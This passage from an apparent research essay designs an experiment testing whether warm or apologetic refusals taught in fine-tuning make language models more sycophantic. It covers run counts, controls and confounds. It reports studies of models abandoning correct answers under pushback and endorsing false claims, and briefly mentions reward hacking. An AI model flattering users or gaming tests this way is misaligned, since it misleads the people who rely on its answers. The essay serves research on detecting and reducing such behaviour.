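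Sometimes a direction appears only because the sample is small. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that would predict, just before a model's second answer, whether it was about to give way. They scored the direction by the probability that it ranks a random case of giving way above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.81 in an early sample of 52 cases from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the score fell to 0.53 on questions that weren't used to find it. Each activation has 1,536 numbers, so it's easy to find a direction that seems to separate 52 cases.

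With the full samples, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.70 for a usable direction. The same method detected perfectly whether a prompt contained pushback, so it could find a strong direction when there was one.

This doesn't contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, because their models were larger and they extracted directions from text that already contained the agreement or praise. Recognising a behaviour in finished text is easier than predicting it. Larger versions of the models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested, or activations elsewhere in the same models, might still contain a usable direction for giving way.

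### What directions can show about training

Even if steering along one direction changed both refusal and sycophancy, training on warm refusals might not move the model along that direction. Fine-tuning makes the training replies more likely, and it could do this by changing only how the model opens its refusals.

Separate directions don't rule out an effect of training either. In Zhong and Li's two models, the cosines between the compliant persona and refusal directions were −0.18 and −0.28, yet steering towards the persona suppressed refusal. Later layers can combine signals that are nearly at right angles earlier in the model. These cosines are also much larger in size than the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions.

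Training can also change two unrelated features at once if the examples contain both. For example, a refusal that begins "I'm so sorry, you're right to want this" both apologises and agrees. Training on replies like this could make the model do more of both, even if the two directions are far apart and the behaviours share no mechanism.

Steering results can fail to predict even the sign of an effect in training. Adding Wang and colleagues' feature to a finished model made it more sycophantic, but adding the feature during training and then removing it made models less sycophantic.

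Their method could still help test the shared-representation route, because it changes what the model learns rather than how a finished model behaves. Suppose training on warm refusals made a model more sycophantic, and supplying the sycophancy direction during that training prevented the increase but random directions did not. That would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity between two directions.

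## What experiment would isolate the effect of refusal style?

Researchers could isolate the effect by training copies of one model to refuse the same requests in different words, then comparing how often each copy endorses false claims. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would need fairly little compute, because detecting a 5-point difference in sycophancy should take only six or seven training runs per refusal style, on a model small enough for a university group to train.

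Existing studies each cover part of this experiment. Kim and Kim changed only the refusals in their training data, but measured mistaken refusals rather than sycophancy. *Emergent Sycophancy* tested how far models went along with users' delusions, but also changed the tone of ordinary answers. *Beyond Compliance* produced apologetic, angry and encouraging refusals by describing the tone in a prompt. Prompting is enough to study how writers react to a refusal, but it doesn't train the model.

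### The versions to compare

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model to write a five-star review in the name of an invented customer. The table shows a possible wording of the refusal for each of seven versions of the training data.

| Version | Refusal | Words | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I can't write this review for your restaurant's page, because it wouldn't come from a real customer." | 17 | Unchanged |
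| Warm | "I can't write this, because it wouldn't come from a real customer. I hope business picks up." | 17 | Unchanged |
| Apologetic | "I'm very sorry, but I can't write this review, because it wouldn't come from a real customer." | 17 | Unchanged |
| Reasoned | "I can't write this review, because it wouldn't come from a real customer and would mislead readers." | 17 | Unchanged |
| Curt | "I can't write this review." | 5 | Unchanged |
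| Conceding | "You deserve better reviews, but I can't write this, because it wouldn't come from a real customer." | 17 | Unchanged |
| Warm answers | Same as neutral | 17 | Warm words added to some |

The main comparison is between the warm and neutral refusals, which give the same reason at the same length. The curt refusal is shorter and gives no reason, so it tests curtness as users encounter it rather than brevity alone.

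The conceding version is separate because refusals that validate the user, like those in *The Granularity Gap*, would train a model on examples of agreement, whether they sounded warm or cold.

The last version separates refusal style from tone in general. It keeps the neutral refusals and adds the same amount of warmth to ordinary answers. If the warm-refusal version has 2,000 refusals that each end with a five-word good wish, this version adds one to 2,000 ordinary answers instead, so an answer about roasting a chicken might end "I hope everyone enjoys dinner." If both versions became equally sycophantic, putting the warm words in refusals would have made no difference.

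The warm-answers control is more likely to raise sycophancy, though, because it trains the model to be warm when answering ordinary questions, which are also what the sycophancy test uses. If warm refusals raised sycophancy just as much, that would suggest that refusals are unusually effective for teaching a model how to treat people.

### Building the training data

1. Find about 2,000 requests that the starting model refuses on every one of several tries, and about 18,000 ordinary messages. Some of the ordinary messages should be harmless questions that sound dangerous, so that every version practises answering them.
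2. Record the starting model's own answers to the ordinary messages and use them in every version. Only the warm-answers version adds anything to them.
3. Have a single model rewrite every refusal in every style, and check a sample by hand to make sure that the reason hasn't changed.
4. Train each version several times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

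The model's own answers are the best choice for step 2 because they give it little new to learn. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of harmless questions, once with human-written answers and once with the model's own. Training on the human-written answers made the model comply with far more unsafe requests. Training on its own answers reduced its safety much less, and with one question set the model was slightly safer after one pass through the data than before training.

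If warm refusals are further than neutral ones from what the starting model would have written, the model trained on them may change more simply because it has more to learn. The researcher can check this by measuring the probability the starting model assigns to each set of refusals. If the probabilities differ a lot, training another model on refusals in an unfamiliar but unemotional style, such as legal language, would show how much of the change comes from unfamiliarity.

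Every style also needs the same number of phrasings. When Kim and Kim replaced the standard opening of their refusals with 15 variants, including formal, concise and empathetic ones, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of the harmless questions in one test, up from 39%. Even putting "Thank you for asking!" before explanations that contained no explicit refusal cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. There are few curt ways to say "I can't write this review", so a curt dataset will tend to be more repetitive than a warm one, and the repetition might make a model trained on it refuse more often.

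Each refusal style must also cover every topic. In another of Kim and Kim's experiments, only the training requests that contained the word "shoot" got an explicit refusal. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while its answers on three of the four other topics hardly changed. If warm refusals mostly concerned self-harm, a model could learn to be warm only on that topic.

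### Checking that only the style changed

Before testing sycophancy, the researcher has to confirm that the trained copies refuse the same requests and that their refusals differ in the intended way. A coder can check the difference in style by applying Li and colleagues' labels, such as apology and empathy, to the copies' refusals of new requests.

The second condition could easily fail. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training raised refusal counts in some cases and lowered them in others. On the same medical questions, Llama-8B refused 708 times before the training and 56 times after it. Mistral-Small refused trivia questions 14 times before and 147 times after. Those counts come from a phrase search, so some of the change may be in wording rather than in how often the models refused. A study of refusal style can't count refusals by phrase search, because its treatment changes the phrases.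 Judges should instead record whether the reply delivered what the user asked for.

Finding no significant difference in refusal rates isn't enough, since a small test could miss a real difference. The researcher should set a limit in advance, say 1 percentage point, and test enough requests to show that the difference is smaller. The researcher should also count the requests on which a warm copy and a neutral copy made different decisions. That count should be no higher than the count for two neutral copies trained with different seeds, which will also disagree on some requests.

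If the decisions do diverge, adding more borderline questions to the shared training data and starting again would be slower but safer than dropping the affected runs and analysing the rest. The warm copies left after dropping runs would be an unusual selection, and whatever kept their refusals stable might also affect their sycophancy.

### Separating the persona and context routes

The first sycophancy test uses fresh conversations about questions that no copy has reason to refuse, such as arithmetic, geography or whether antibiotics cure colds. These conversations contain no refusals, so an earlier refusal can't explain a difference between the warm and neutral copies.

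Blank and colleagues' pushback test would work well. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Using only questions that every copy answers correctly gives all the copies the same test, but it excludes the questions that only some get right. Models probably give way most easily on those, so it is also worth reporting how often each copy changes its answer across all the questions it first got right. As *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues, the number of changed answers also depends on how firmly a model held them. The copies' answer probabilities would show whether warm refusals made a model more deferential or only less sure of its answers.

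Judges shouldn't know which version of the model wrote a reply. Warm wording could reveal this, so it is better to show them only the model's final answer. For social sycophancy, the wording is part of what they score, so they need the whole reply and a measure like FIGS, which scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy.

Even in a fresh conversation, a copy might open its answer warmly and then be influenced by that opening. Asking for a one-letter answer would help rule this out. If the warm copies still gave in more often, warm words in the reply couldn't be the reason.

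The context test puts a refusal earlier in the conversation. The researcher gives each copy the same request for a fake review, then inserts either a neutral or a warm refusal as the model's reply. The user then asks about antibiotics. Suppose a neutral copy endorses 12% of false claims after the neutral refusal and 15% after the warm one. The extra 3 points come from the warm refusal in the context, because the copy and the rest of the conversation are the same.

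Two controls would help interpret the results: a conversation with no earlier turn, and one in which the model has answered a harmless question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that some models became more sycophantic even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that an earlier refusal made some models more likely to comply with a smaller follow-up request and others less likely.

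The context test requires no training, so researchers could run it on existing models now, and it would be sensible to start there. It is also more precise, because each comparison uses the same model twice and the model's peculiarities largely cancel out.

If the trained copies differ in fresh conversations, a follow-up could test whether the default persona is responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that habits spread less when a model learned them under a system prompt far from its default persona. The researcher could train one copy on the warm refusals with no system prompt and another on the same refusals with a prompt describing a very different character, then measure sycophancy in both with no system prompt. If the default persona is responsible, the first copy's sycophancy should change more.

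Zhao and colleagues also developed a training penalty that keeps a model close to a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it reduced reward hacking (passing a test by exploiting its flaws) from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, while preserving the gains in accuracy. If the penalty left refusals warm but removed the extra sycophancy, the persona route would look more likely. This would only be suggestive, because penalizing a model for departing from its usual replies could also block other kinds of spread.

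### How many training runs?

Two copies trained on identical data with different seeds will have somewhat different sycophancy scores. The experiment needs enough runs to tell the effect of refusal style from this random variation. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same version, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 3 points and a difference of 5 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 9 ÷ 25 ≈ 5.6, so each version needs at least six runs. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, and estimating it from the runs raises the number to seven.

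The 3 points are an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how much sycophancy varies between runs of this kind. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the effect of training randomness on behavioural measures such as biases is largely unexplored. Results for other measures suggest that 3 points is plausible but perhaps optimistic. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, five runs on the same data produced models that complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests. That 9-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

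Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) spent weeks interpreting differences between models they had trained to reason in Greek, then retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe.

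The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to about 28. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that the scores aren't normally distributed and that about one run in three goes wrong. The language their models reasoned in didn't vary between seeds. Sycophancy could vary as the scores did or stay constant as the language did, so the researcher should train several neutral copies first and use their results to choose the number of runs.

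The table shows how many runs per version the formula gives.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 points | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| 2 points | 16 | 36 | 76 |

Seven versions with six runs each make 42 training runs, which is manageable with small models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, and Fraser and colleagues produced 150 saved models on one type of GPU. But six runs per version are enough only for a comparison chosen in advance, such as warm against neutral. Comparing all six other versions with neutral makes a false positive more likely, and the standard correction for this raises the number of runs needed to nine per version.

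Small effects would take too many runs to detect. If refusals contributed only their proportional share of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, that share would be about 0.6 points, and detecting it would take nearly 400 runs per version. A larger share of refusals in the training data might produce a larger effect, but would also make the training less like a real assistant's.

### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

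Testing a trained model on another thousand questions takes far less compute than training another model. For this reason, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) bases most of its results on a single model per condition, although it repeats the final fine-tuning for one of its models.

Asking more questions makes one copy's score more precise, but doesn't show how a different copy would have scored. Similarly, giving one pupil from each class a 10,000-question exam wouldn't help much in comparing two teaching methods. We would learn which pupil knew more, but the difference might have nothing to do with the teaching.

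Suppose the true rate of sycophancy is about 15%. With 1,000 independent questions, the random choice of questions adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.1 points to each copy's score. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 1.1²) = 3.2 points. Using 10,000 questions reduces it only to about 3.0, and adding more cannot bring it below 3.

With one run per version, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of at least 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. Even if refusal style had no effect, a gap of 5 points or more would appear about 24% of the time. A very large set of questions would still make the result look very precise, because the usual error bar reflects only the choice of questions.

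The same problem arises if every run uses the same rewritten refusals. Any effect could then come from the particular wording, such as an odd phrase that recurs in the warm set, rather than from the style. Giving each run its own set of rewrites includes variation in wording in the comparison.

### Hidden signals from the refusals' author

The copies could differ because different models wrote their refusals, regardless of the refusals' style. Models can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. One model examined in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Blank and colleagues showed that sycophancy can spread in a similar way, through preference data that looked neutral.

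Their further tests suggest that the training method matters a great deal. Training OLMo 3 to imitate the better replies raised sycophancy by less than half as much as direct preference optimisation did. Six other methods that contrast better replies with worse ones raised it at least as much as direct preference optimisation. An experimenter should therefore avoid training on pairs in which the warm refusal counts as better and the curt one as worse, because the model would learn from every difference between the two, including unintended ones.

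Imitation also carries some risk, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

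For OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled the share of correct answers the model abandoned, whereas Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Blank and colleagues made one short objection to answers that every model had got right. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last with citations, on mathematical and medical questions. If the starting model already gives in most of the time, training may have less room to make a difference, so a test on which it gives in only occasionally would be better.

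Using one model to write every style of refusal removes the most obvious source of a hidden signal. But a model told to sound warm may also become more sycophantic as it writes, which could leave traces in the text. A placebo comparison would test how much such traces matter. Two models, one very sycophantic and one not, would each write a set of neutral refusals, and the researcher would train copies on each set. If the copies differed in sycophancy, the text would be passing on its author's sycophancy, and a difference between the effects of warm and neutral refusals would be hard to attribute to style.

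This experiment would use only 2,000 refusals, which is somewhat reassuring because Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 preference pairs to reproduce the full increase in sycophancy. The increase was gradual, though, so 2,000 refusals could still raise sycophancy slightly.

### The training method and the amount of training

Side effects of fine-tuning can also depend on the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to trick into giving harmful help, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they had diverged. Models trained by plain imitation or direct preference optimisation became easier to trick as training went on. Two objectives with tighter constraints limited this increase, including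 one that penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Plain imitation and direct preference optimisation increased agreement with statements expressing these traits at the largest budgets, while the two constrained objectives produced no statistically significant change. A refusal-style experiment could therefore find a persona effect with one training objective and none with another.

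This evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of successful attacks, averaged over all amounts of training, differed clearly between objectives on only one of the four datasets. The preference-based methods also learned from unsafe replies used as bad examples, which plain imitation didn't have. But guarding against the problem takes little extra work, so every version should use the same objective, and the researcher should repeat the warm-neutral comparison with a penalty on drifting from the original model.

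If warm refusals had no effect after one pass through the data, the training might have been too light to change the model's character. Two thousand refusals of 17 words come to roughly 45,000 tokens, and the objectives compared in *Objective Matters* hardly differed in that range. Testing each copy at several points during training would show whether a difference was starting to appear.

### Artificial traces of narrow training

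A model trained on examples that share a feature may carry that feature into everything it does. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They recorded each model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages and subtracted its activations on the same tokens from before the training. When they steered a model with this difference, it wrote text resembling its training data, even when asked for a joke about a barista.

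An AI agent that was given these traces and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

Warm refusals also share a theme, so a copy of the model trained on little else might become slightly warmer in every reply. The researcher could mistake this for the persona route. The training would have caused the change, but the same effect might never occur in a commercial model, where refusals are a small part of a varied training mixture.

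In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one unrelated document for every ten training examples considerably weakened the traces of narrow training, but some models then learned the intended lesson less well. The nine ordinary answers for every refusal in this design should dilute the shared theme, but the researcher should still compare the copies' activations on unrelated text and check whether steering with the difference produces good wishes. Repeating the main comparison with more and fewer ordinary answers would be even more informative. If the extra sycophancy disappeared with dilution while the refusals stayed warm, it was probably an artefact of narrow training.

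The most realistic version of the experiment would rewrite only the refusals in a model's original supervised fine-tuning data and rerun that stage from the preceding checkpoint, rather than add another fine-tuning stage. A well-funded group could do this with OLMo 3 or SmolLM3, whose developers have published their training data and intermediate models. Each run would cost much more, so this version makes most sense as a follow-up to a positive result from the cheaper experiment.

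### What each result would mean

The table applies if the copies refuse the same requests and the comparison has enough runs. All differences are relative to the neutral version.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Warm refusals raise sycophantic agreement in fresh conversations, and warm answers don't | Refusals teach the model something that general friendliness doesn't, as the persona route suggests |
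| Warm refusals and warm answers raise it about equally | Tone matters, wherever the model learns it |
| Only an inserted warm refusal raises it, including in untrained models | The context route |
| Only the conceding version raises it | Practice in agreeing matters, and warmth doesn't |
| Warm refusals lower it, and models still accept good evidence | Practice in disagreeing kindly |
| Curt refusals lower it, but models also reject good evidence | The model has become stubborn |
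| Warm refusals raise validation scores but not agreement | The model is friendlier, and perhaps no more sycophantic |
| No version differs from neutral | Refusal style is a local habit, or its effect is too small to detect |

The first result would also fit the shared-representation route.

A finding of no difference would need careful wording. With seven runs per version and a standard deviation of 3 points, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −3.5 to +3.5 points. This would rule out a 5-point effect but not a 2-point effect, which could still matter in a product that answers millions of questions a day.

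A positive result would need repeating in at least one other model family, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training clearly raised sycophancy in some models and hardly changed it in others. More runs of the same model would only make the estimate for that model more precise.
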